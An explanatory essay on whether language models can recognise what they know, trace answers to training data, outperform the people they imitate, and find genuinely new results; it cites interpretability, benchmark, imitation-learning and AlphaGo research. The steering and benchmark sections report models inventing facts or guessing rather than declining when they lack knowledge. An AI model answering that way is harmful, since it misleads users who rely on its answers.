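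Discoveries can look ordinary. Before Varignon published his theorem about the midpoints of a quadrilateral's sides, geometry books used all of its words in similar sentences. A model trained on such books might well assign the theorem about the same probability as theorems it had seen or a false statement about midpoints. The gap that Garov and Chaudhuri rely on would then be missing. Changing one word of a known theorem can produce a new theorem, while printing the old one in capital letters changes nearly every character but leaves its meaning unchanged. To tell these cases apart, a detector would need features that track what a statement asserts and whether it follows from known results by a routine step. Training on the wording of old theorems does not guarantee that a model has such features.

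## Does a language model know whether it is recalling an answer or working one out?

A language model that prints a correct proof may have reproduced it from a paper in its training data or assembled it from simpler steps, and the printed text can be identical either way. If the two processes leave different traces, those traces are in the model's internal state. This state is a list of a thousand or more numbers that the model computes for each word or word fragment and revises layer by layer before it outputs anything. Researchers can measure how strongly a fixed pattern, called a *direction*, is present in the list. They can also add more of the pattern while the model runs, which is called *steering*, to test whether it influences the output.

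### Features that respond to familiar names

A detector of discoveries would have to notice when one changed word turns a known statement into a new one. Language models contain something like this, at least for names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked each model for facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between.

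They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites the internal state as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Many of the entries, or features, respond to something a person can describe. For each feature, they computed the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did, and kept the features that separated the two groups for all four types of name. The features that separated them best were in the middle layers. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

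Steering showed that these features affect what the model does. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names, and it sometimes declined to answer. It declined almost every time when they strengthened the unknown-name feature, and far less often when they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The steering was also strong, about twice the size of the internal state, though the researchers compared it with equally strong steering along random features.

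Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the mechanism. Some components of the model, called attention heads, fetch facts about a name from the place in the text where the name occurs. The unknown-name feature weakens their attention to the name, so they fetch fewer facts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found that circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names determine whether the model answers a factual question or replies that it doesn't know. Refusal is the default, and features for known names switch it off. The paper uses this to explain some invented answers. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact needed to answer. This evidence comes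 from worked examples, so the counts for Gemma are a better guide to the size of the effect.

The Karpathy case shows that a model can recognise a name without having the answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal of whether the answer would be right, using questions that an older Gemma chat model had answered rightly or wrongly. The best feature they found separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73.2%, where guessing gives 50%, so it is useful but far from reliable. It also responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation".

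An internal signal also may not show up in what a model says about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering the features that govern refusal shifted the answer only a little, so these features affect the model's direct answers about its knowledge much less than they affect refusal.

### A direction for recall and reasoning

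A signal that separates recall from reasoning would be closer to what a test for discovery needs. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported such a signal in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2). They assembled questions that call for reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and others that call for memory, such as the capital of the USA. For some of the questions, another model, GPT-4o, scored how much reasoning each one needed. The researchers then calculated the direction by taking the model's average internal state at the end of the reasoning questions and subtracting the average for the memory questions.

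The direction separated the two groups across subjects and in both English and Chinese. The rank correlation between a question's position along the direction and its score from GPT-4o was 0.84 in Llama 3 and 0.75 in Mistral, where 1 would mean identical order. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary between the groups.

For the causal test, the researchers pushed the state towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards memory on memory questions. Gemma 2 gained the most. Its score on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, rose from 29.2% to 44.7%, and its score on the memory part rose from 37.5% to 50.1%. Gains on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, and Mistral gained nothing on the multilingual version. In one example, Llama 3 had to give the speed of a sound wave after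 its frequency quadrupled. It calculated a quarter of the original speed, but after a push towards memory it correctly answered that the speed stays the same.

These results show that the direction matters to performance. They are weaker evidence that it reveals how a model reached a given answer, because the researchers measured it at the end of the question, before the answer began. For example, a request to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational looks like a reasoning question, but the proof appears many times in any training data that includes textbooks. The direction could correctly classify the request as a reasoning question without showing whether the model is reciting the proof.

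*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) followed up with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and better controls. Nabi first compared mathematics problems with factual questions, but the length of a question alone identified its type about 96.5% of the time. Nabi therefore built a set of 400 questions, half of each type, with similar lengths. A single direction classified 99.75% of these correctly, as well as a classifier that used all 1,024 numbers in the state. But a classifier that only counted words, giving rare ones more weight, reached 96%, so most of what the direction picks up could be vocabulary. Hong and colleagues had argued against this kind of shortcut because their direction worked across languages and formats. That is evidence against reliance on particular words, but their direction could still be detecting mathematics problems, which are recognisable in any language.

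Nabi then compared the model with a version that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. A direction still separated the two types of question perfectly, but it was a different one. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.453, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. Anyone using such a direction as a monitor would have to find it again after further training. Nabi also did not equate factual recall with memorisation, since a model may answer a factual question by reasoning.

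### How often models guess when they do not know

Whatever signals a model has inside, its behaviour shows how much use it makes of them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a benchmarking firm, asks factual questions and lets the model decline. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* puts the number of questions at 3,000. The test's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

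Correct answers do not enter into it. A model that answers 60 questions in 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%. In other words, the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported these figures in autumn 2026:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
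| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

Differences in knowledge do not explain this spread. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the rates, these scores imply that Carbon answered about 59% of all questions correctly and less than 5% wrongly, while Opus answered about 65% correctly and about 17% wrongly. In a more extreme case from April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the previous version of the test, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%.

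The rate can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for that Google model in November 2025, a year before Argon's 4%.

A low rate can mislead, however, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The lowest rate in a September list from Artificial Analysis was 1%, for the very small model MiniCPM5-1B. The rate depends on both a model's ability to recognise its ignorance and its willingness to admit it, and the Gemma experiments show that steering can change the willingness without teaching the model any facts. A high rate could therefore mean that the model has no usable signal of its own ignorance or that it was trained to answer regardless. Carbon's result is more informative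 than MiniCPM's because Carbon declined often and still answered most questions correctly.

### Knowing a fact, having seen a text, having something new

All of this evidence concerns whether a model can supply an answer. Suppose a model prints a correct proof and adds a sentence about its origin. The sentence might state that the model knows the result, that its training data contained the proof, or that the proof is new. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

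A model can know a fact without having seen it. One that can multiply will give 4,817 × 63 = 303,471 whether or not any training document contains that product. A model can also fail to recall a fact that was in its training text. Ferrando and colleagues labelled a name unknown when the model got facts about it wrong, but the model may well have been trained on some of those names without retaining anything it could retrieve. Such names are unknown to the model but not new to it. Training does not store a list of documents that the model could consult.

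Detecting whether a result is new is harder still. An unfamiliar name in a question might indicate that the subject is new to the model, but a new theorem may contain only familiar terms, as Varignon's did. A model's memory also can't settle whether anyone has already recorded a result. The questions in AA-Omniscience all have known answers, so a model could identify every question it couldn't answer and still be unable to distinguish an unsolved problem from a solved one whose solution it had never encountered.

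### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A *membership test* lets outsiders estimate whether a text was in a model's training data, which the model itself cannot report. The simplest version checks whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability. This has the same weakness as density scores for pictures, since a model also gives high probability to plain, predictable sentences it was not trained on. A better version compares the text with similar texts known to be absent from the training data. If those texts are more recent or cover other topics, though, the test may detect the difference in date or topic instead of membership.

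Whole collections are easier to test than single passages. Suppose training on a collection raises its passages' scores by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. For one passage, that gives an AUROC of about 0.53, which is nearly useless. But the average over 1,000 independent passages would be about three standard errors above the value expected without training on them, which is fairly strong evidence. A test can therefore provide good evidence that a model was trained on a set of exam questions without showing whether it was trained on any particular one. For a suspected discovery, the question is usually whether the model was trained on one particular proof or idea.

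Another approach is to change the questions. Hong and colleagues used GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 problems from GSM8K and generates 50 variants of each by altering the numbers and other details. If a model solves the originals by reasoning, weakening the reasoning direction should lower its scores on the originals and the variants about equally. Scores on the variants fell more, and a mild weakening slightly improved scores on the originals. Hong and colleagues suspect that GSM8K had leaked into the models' training data. Leakage would fit the pattern, but the variants may also be harder in ways that make them more sensitive to any disturbance. The result therefore supports the suspicion about GSM8K as a whole but doesn't show whether a model had memorized any particular problem.

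### Tracing an answer to its source

With the training data available, a direct search can replace these inferences. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, presented a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow. Looking up a phrase is like using a dictionary, because each comparison halves what is left to search, so about 42 comparisons are enough for four trillion positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the main steps:

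1. Split the model's output into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training text.
3. Adjust the ends of each run so that it does not cut through a word.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

The tool then retrieves documents that contain the remaining runs and ranks them by relevance. In the survey's example, a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, one match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". This phrase appears in the training text, but the model may not have taken it from there, since many writers could produce the same phrase and separate matches can come from unrelated documents.

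*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to OLMo-2-32B, a model from the same institute, as it reasoned about moral questions in several languages. Little of the output matched the training text word for word. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the intermediate reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision. The low share for decisions does not show that the model worked them out itself. A decision is much shorter than the reasoning behind it, so the tool has less text to match, and a verdict such as "acceptable" can't be traced by its wording even if the model learned it from a single document.

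Changes of wording cause a more serious problem. A programmer can rename every variable in a program without changing what the program does, and each new name breaks a run of matching text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured the effect in preliminary experiments. A method scored 1 when it ranked the true source first, 1/2 when it ranked it second, and so on. On extracts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace averaged 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below HST, a competing method. OLMoTrace did better on extracts of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. In longer extracts, the renaming left only short matching fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer came first.

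Mathematics allows much deeper rewording. The pupil who proved the midpoint theorem drew a diagonal and applied a rule about triangles. Someone else could label the corners A, B, C and D, treat them as vectors, and calculate. The step from the midpoint of AB to the midpoint of BC is

(B + C)/2 − (A + B)/2 = (C − A)/2

and the step from the midpoint of DA to the midpoint of CD is

(C + D)/2 − (D + A)/2 = (C − A)/2

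The two sides are equal and parallel, so the figure is a parallelogram. The expression C − A is the pupil's diagonal, and both proofs depend on two opposite sides each being half of it. Yet the proofs might not share any run of five words. If the first proof had been in a model's training data and the model produced the second, the tool would find no useful match, even though the model had taken the central idea from the first.

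A long verbatim match is good evidence of recall, but a model can also recall an idea in different words, so the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the idea is new to it. A search for matching text can miss a proof that reuses a published argument without attribution. Removing the relevant knowledge from the training data would give firmer evidence, but whoever removes it must also recognise the idea in unfamiliar wording.

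## Can a system that imitates people outperform them?

Some models that have only learned to copy people's choices score higher than every one of the people they copied. This matters for discovery because a model that could do no better than its teachers would have little chance of finding anything they had missed. A small example, worked by hand, shows how an imitator can outscore its teachers.

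### Why a perfect copy is only average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, start with a case in which imitation can't win. Suppose k experts answer questions, and each training example records the answer of one expert picked at random. Write fᵢ(y | x) for the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A learner with unlimited examples and no limit on what it can represent will end up with the average of the experts:

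f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Now give every answer a reward, and let R be the average reward that someone earns on a test. A model that picks answers with the experts' average probabilities also earns their average reward:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

A perfect imitator's score is an average of its experts' scores, so it can never beat the best expert, and it does worse than that expert unless all of them are equally good. Zhang and colleagues call the opposite outcome *transcendence*, defined as R(model) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ). This standard is demanding because the model has to beat its best teacher, not just a typical one.

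### How a lower temperature turns the average into a vote

With most language models, the program that picks the output can adjust the model's probabilities using a setting called *temperature*, written τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the answers that were already most likely, and as τ approaches 0 the program always picks the top one. Since the model has learned the experts' average, the top answer is the one with the most support among them, so picking it is in effect taking a vote.

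Three experts take a test of six questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Ana gets question 1 wrong, Ben gets 2 and 3 wrong, and Carla gets 4, 5 and 6 wrong. On every question exactly two of the three are right, so the imitator gives the right answer a probability of 2/3. At τ = 0.5 it squares the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 to get 4/9 and 1/9, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2.

| Who answers | Expected score out of 6 |
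|---|---|
| Ana | 5 |
| Ben | 4 |
| Carla | 3 |
| Imitator at τ = 1 | 4 |
| Imitator at τ = 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Imitator at τ = 0.25 | 5.6 |
| Imitator as τ approaches 0 | 6 |

At τ = 1 the imitator matches the experts' average, as the proof requires. It still trails Ana at τ = 0.5 but beats her at τ = 0.25. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if always picking the top answer would beat the best expert.

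The experts don't have to be right most of the time. Suppose two experts each pick the right move with probability 0.4 and a blunder with probability 0.6, but each makes a different blunder. Averaged over the two experts, the right move has probability 0.4 and each blunder has probability 0.3, so a model trained on both and run at a temperature near zero almost always picks the right move. A single expert can also be enough if that expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random, because the random picks don't make any wrong answer more likely than the best one.

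The vote can't remove a mistake that most of the experts share. Suppose Ana also gives Ben's wrong answers to questions 2 and 3. The vote is then wrong on both, and the imitator scores 4, no better than Ben, who is now the best of the three. Lowering the temperature does harm on those two questions, because it cuts the chance of a right answer from 1/3 to zero.

### Chess players who learned from weaker players

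Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with ChessFormer, a group of language models with 50 million parameters each. The models trained on transcripts of games drawn from about a billion on the website Lichess. ChessFormer 1000 trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and the limits for ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 were 1300 and 1500. The transcripts contained only the moves and result of each game, without the board, the rules of chess or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

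At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. ChessFormer 1000 was therefore about 500 points above its strongest teachers, which corresponds to an expected score of about 95% against them under the usual rating formula. The advantage appeared only at low temperatures. ChessFormer 1500 did not outperform its teachers at any temperature.

To find the source of the gain, the researchers took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at near-zero temperature and sampled 100 alternative moves at τ = 1 for each move it made. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at τ = 1. These results are roughly what one would expect if weak players make reasonable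 moves until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

After about the fifteenth move, nearly every chess position is unique, so teachers rarely "vote" on the same one. The model has to pool what players did in similar positions. Zhang and colleagues found that its internal states reflected who was winning, which makes such pooling plausible but doesn't prove it. Because positions so rarely repeat, ChessFormer also constantly played from positions that were new to it, and probably absent from recorded games, while performing at the level of an ordinary club player.

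The researchers think ChessFormer 1500 failed because the players it learned from were too much alike. In their account, a player rated 1000 can pass for one rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but players rated 1500 tend to share the same gaps, so they don't play like a 2000-rated player making random errors. The researchers measured how varied the human moves were in common positions and found that variety fell as the rating limit rose. This evidence is thin, because there were only three datasets and the measure left out most of the middle of the game, where positions seldom recur. A limit on what a 50-million-parameter network can do without seeing the board would produce the same failure.

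The researchers tested the role of diversity more directly with an artificial task. Five simulated experts sorted points into ten classes, each using its own distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels outperformed the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. The researchers also found that lowering the temperature improved several language models' answers on a reading-comprehension test, but they did not compare those answers with the abilities of the people who wrote the training text. The improvement is therefore evidence that lowering the temperature removes errors in general, but it is little evidence of transcendence.

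### Selecting the right expert and combining several

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a system can outperform its best teacher: *skill denoising* (the paper's term for voting), *skill selection* and *skill generalisation*.

Skill selection becomes possible once an assumption in the original proof goes, namely that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. In real text, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer writes 90% of the answers about law and gets 90% of them right, while a cryptographer writes the other 10% and gets 30% of those right. For questions about cryptography the roles are reversed. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, each expert scores 60%. A perfect imitator scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% on both kinds, and it does so at τ = 1, with no vote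 at all. If the two experts wrote equally often about both subjects, the imitator would drop back to 60%. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence of this kind requires

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

where r is an expert's expected reward on a question, g is the share of the training answers to that question that come from the expert, and E is the average over the test. In words, the better expert on a question has to be the one who tends to write about it.

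To test the taxonomy, Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world from a real database. Each fact in the database links two things by a relation, such as a person to a country by "place of birth". The researchers kept this structure but replaced the names with invented ones, so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. Simulated experts, each with its own mix of true and false beliefs, then wrote paragraphs about this world.

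In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at zero temperature, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The right answer to a question is usually the most common one, because about 20 of the 100 experts give it and the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong ones. The experts' errors were independent by design, which makes the method look better than it would with real people, who pick up many of their errors from one another.

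The selection experiment divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert some areas of competence. The researchers varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, an expert who was right about 5% of an area would write down only 5% of the facts in it. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more outside their areas of competence.

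Skill generalisation comes closest to discovery, because no teacher knows the answer. Suppose one expert knows only which town a singer was born in, and another knows only who that town's mayor is. Neither can name the mayor of the singer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 sentences that each combined two facts known to the same expert, so that the model could learn what such combinations look like. Then they tested it on combinations of facts known to different experts.

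The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with about 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. The gain is real but modest, especially since the model had learned the single facts almost perfectly. The score rose steadily with more examples of combined facts, and rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised it to 37%. The largest improvement, to above 60%, came from letting the model write out the intermediate step (the name of the town) before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation back into selection, because some expert knows each step.

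These combined facts are new to the teachers, but they are about as routine as a new result can be, since anyone who had read both experts would have inferred them in one step. The experiment is still useful because it measures how often a model takes that step unprompted, and a billion-parameter model mostly did not.

### What happens when the imitator leaves the demonstrated path

A vote among teachers can help an imitator only in situations that some of them demonstrated. In a long task, each choice affects which situation comes next, so a small error can lead the imitator into situations that no teacher demonstrated. For instance, a driver who keeps to the middle of the road provides no examples of how to get back from the edge.

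Suppose an imitator makes an error with probability ε at each step while it is in situations like those in the demonstrations, and never returns to such situations after its first error. In a task of T steps, a first error at step 1 spoils all T steps, a first error at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore about ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or roughly εT²/2. With ε = 0.001, the imitator spoils about 5 steps of a 100-step task and about 19 of a 200-step task, on average. If each error spoiled only its own step, those averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

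Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit of this kind. If J is the total cost of a task in which no single step costs more than 1, then

J(imitator) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

and there are tasks in which the loss really does grow with the square of the length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed what this looks like in a racing game whose track floats in space. A person steered the kart, and a program learned to steer from the images on the screen. Recording more laps did not reduce the number of times the program fell off, because the laps were nearly identical and none of them showed how to recover. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its imitator often ended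 up pressed against an obstacle, where it had never seen anyone jump, and stayed there.

Their remedy, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is to go back to the teacher with the learner's own situations:

1. Train the learner on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner perform the task, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what to do in each of those situations.
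4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat.

After 15 rounds, with one lap of data per round, the kart never fell off the track. The limit on the extra loss becomes roughly uTε, where T is the length of the task and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. When the teacher can recover in a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin everything, u may be as large as T, and the limit again grows with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that in the worst case a teacher who answers questions is no more help than recordings alone.

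### How far later theory softens the limit

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that recordings can be much better than the old limit suggests. They analysed learners that fit the teacher's choices with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a learner according to how little probability it gave to what the teacher did. Developers train language models on text in the same way. For a teacher who always acts the same way in the same situation, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's shortfall in total reward is at most

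8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded runs, R is the most reward that a run can earn and |Π| is the number of strategies the learner chooses among. The length of the task does not appear. The reason is that a learner can only leave the teacher's path from a point on that path. Recordings of the path are therefore enough to limit the chance of ever leaving it, and leaving it once can cost at most R. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitators worse.

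The result's main condition is that the learner can represent the teacher's strategy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when it can't, as when a small model has to match a much larger one or all the text on the internet. In the worst case, errors again grow with length, even when the learner could have represented a good approximation. No training method that simply adds up a penalty for each word avoids this, although other methods can in principle, with much more computation.

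Robots face a further difficulty because a steering angle can be wrong by any small amount, whereas a chess move either matches the teacher's or doesn't. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a simple, smooth imitator can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid this problem, and some more complicated strategies, such as committing to several actions at once, appear to reduce it. Recent measurements suggest that the problem matters in practice. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports that letting a robot's controller replan after an injected error often stopped the error from growing but rarely made it shrink, and recommends explicitly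 training robots to recover. Imitation is not the weaker method in general, however, since the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks on which competing reinforcement-learning methods failed.

In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask when a learner can outperform a teacher who makes random slips over a long task. For a single answer, lowering the temperature is enough to outperform the teacher. Over many steps, the slips also damage the recordings, because everything after a slip may show the wrong path. If the teacher slips with probability η at each step, the number of recordings the learner needs can grow like (1/(1 − η))^T, where T is the number of steps in the task. With one slip in a hundred steps, that factor is about 20,000 for a task of 1,000 steps and about 500 million for 2,000. If the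 learner can ask the teacher about situations it encounters itself, the number of rounds of questions it needs grows at most with the square of the task's length.

The experiments fit this. In one, a teacher added 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. At each step it had a 20% chance of going wrong, after which the rest of its work was nonsense. Learners that imitated its recorded work learned nothing, even after more than a million examples. Learners that always took their own most probable step, and asked the teacher about the situations that followed, reached perfect accuracy. In another experiment, the teacher was a language model running at such a high temperature that it solved none of the school mathematics problems in a test. One version of the method still trained a smaller model to solve some of them. The teacher's probabilities evidently contained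 useful information about the next word, although its finished answers did not.

### The model gets no sign that it has passed its teachers

These gains come from making better use of what the teachers collectively knew. Zhang and colleagues write of their own result that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach. Abreu and colleagues also say that their taxonomy leaves out "skill discovery". Even the combined facts that no expert knew were only one step away from sentences in the training data.

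The training gives the model no signal that it has surpassed the players it imitates. ChessFormer 1000 learned to predict the moves of weak players, including their blunders, and was penalized for preferring a better move whenever the human had played a worse one. The researchers lowered the temperature, and they found that the model was stronger than the players it had imitated by having it play Stockfish.

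The model could not have worked this out from its own probabilities. In the example of the three experts, the imitator gives 2/3 to one answer to question 2 and 1/3 to the other. When only Ben is wrong, the favoured answer is right, and following it helps the imitator beat Ana. When Ana shares Ben's mistake, the favoured answer is wrong, but the probabilities are the same. To tell the two cases apart, the model needs information that does not come from the experts' choices, such as whether the answer worked. ChessFormer's transcripts included the result of every game, but only as more text to predict, and its training did not reward winning. AlphaGo's developers added a reward for winning after training the Go program on human games.

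## What can a system learn from outcomes that its teachers never showed it?

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of the second game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's account of the match, puts the chance of that move at 1 in 10,000 and says it helped win the game. Lee had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but after seeing the move he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

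AlphaGo started by imitating people, but the reward for winning gave it a reason to prefer a move that people would almost never play.

### How the program could pick such a move

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes the three-stage training method for the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui five months before the match with Lee.

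The first was imitation. A network trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs learned to estimate the probability P that such a player would choose each legal move. In positions it had not trained on, its top choice matched the human move 57% of the time.

The developers then copied the network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. After this training, it won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

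The third stage produced a separate *value network*, which predicts the winner from a given position. Training it on human games failed. Neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised results, and its error on new positions was about twice its error on familiar ones. The developers then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself, and the difference almost vanished.

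During a game, AlphaGo combines these parts by simulating continuations. At each step of a simulation it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried move a, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. N is the number of simulations from the position, N(a) is the number that tried move a, and c is a constant. Each new position gets a score that is half the value network's prediction and half the result of a fast, crude play-out to the end of the game. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

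Suppose c is 5 and only two moves matter. The conventional one has P = 0.5 and leads to an even game, so its Q is 0. The strange one has P = 0.0001, and its Q also counts as 0 until it is tried. At first every simulation goes to the conventional move, but its bonus shrinks with each visit while the strange move's bonus slowly grows. After about 5,000 simulations both bonuses are near 0.035, and AlphaGo tries the strange move. If the result is 0.2, the strange move is far ahead and gets almost all the simulations that follow. After roughly 5,000 more, it is the most visited move, so AlphaGo plays it.

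The outcome depends on whether the search tries the strange move at all. If the conventional move had a Q of 0.1, the search would first try the strange move only after about 50,000 simulations, and it might run out of time before then. The 2017 blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* concludes that the move was not inevitable, partly because self-play might never have explored moves of that kind. It also argues that the move's high value must have come from the value network, since the crude play-outs imitated people. That is likely but not certain, because human-like play after an unusual move can also show that the move is strong.

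### How human a move is, and how good

AlphaGo had two estimates for each move it had examined: P, how likely a human player was to choose it, and Q, how good it was. The developers had tried computing P with the stronger, self-trained copy, but the program played better with the network that imitated human players, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

A low P combined with a high Q would be a reasonable sign that a move was new to the teachers. Anyone with access to the program's memory could have listed such moves. AlphaGo itself did not, because it used P and Q only to decide where to search.

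A low P by itself means little. If a position offers 100 moves with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, a strong player will choose one of them about once in every hundred such positions, usually by mistake. The sign therefore depends on Q being right. In the fourth game against Lee, AlphaGo misjudged his move 78, which Go players call "God's Touch" and which helped him win. According to Google DeepMind, that move also had a chance of 1 in 10,000. Under the search formula, a move with a tiny P gets few simulations, which leaves its Q unreliable, and this may be one reason for the misjudgment. A list of moves with a low P and a high Q would have left out move 78, though it was as inventive as move 37, and would have included any bad move with a low P that the value network overrated.

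In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. That level of play evidently didn't require human examples. But AlphaGo Zero had no estimate of what a person would do, because its P came from its own earlier searches. To find out which of its moves were new to human players, someone had to compare them with human games.

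### Why language models start from human text

A system can learn Go starting from random play because a position has at most a few hundred legal moves and every game produces a winner. A language model that started with random words would almost never write a correct proof, so it would almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore start with a *base model* that has learned to imitate text, then reward it when a verifier accepts its final answer.

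A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer the score

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, it scores about 2.65 and the others about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of eight answers contains a correct one less than 1% of the time.

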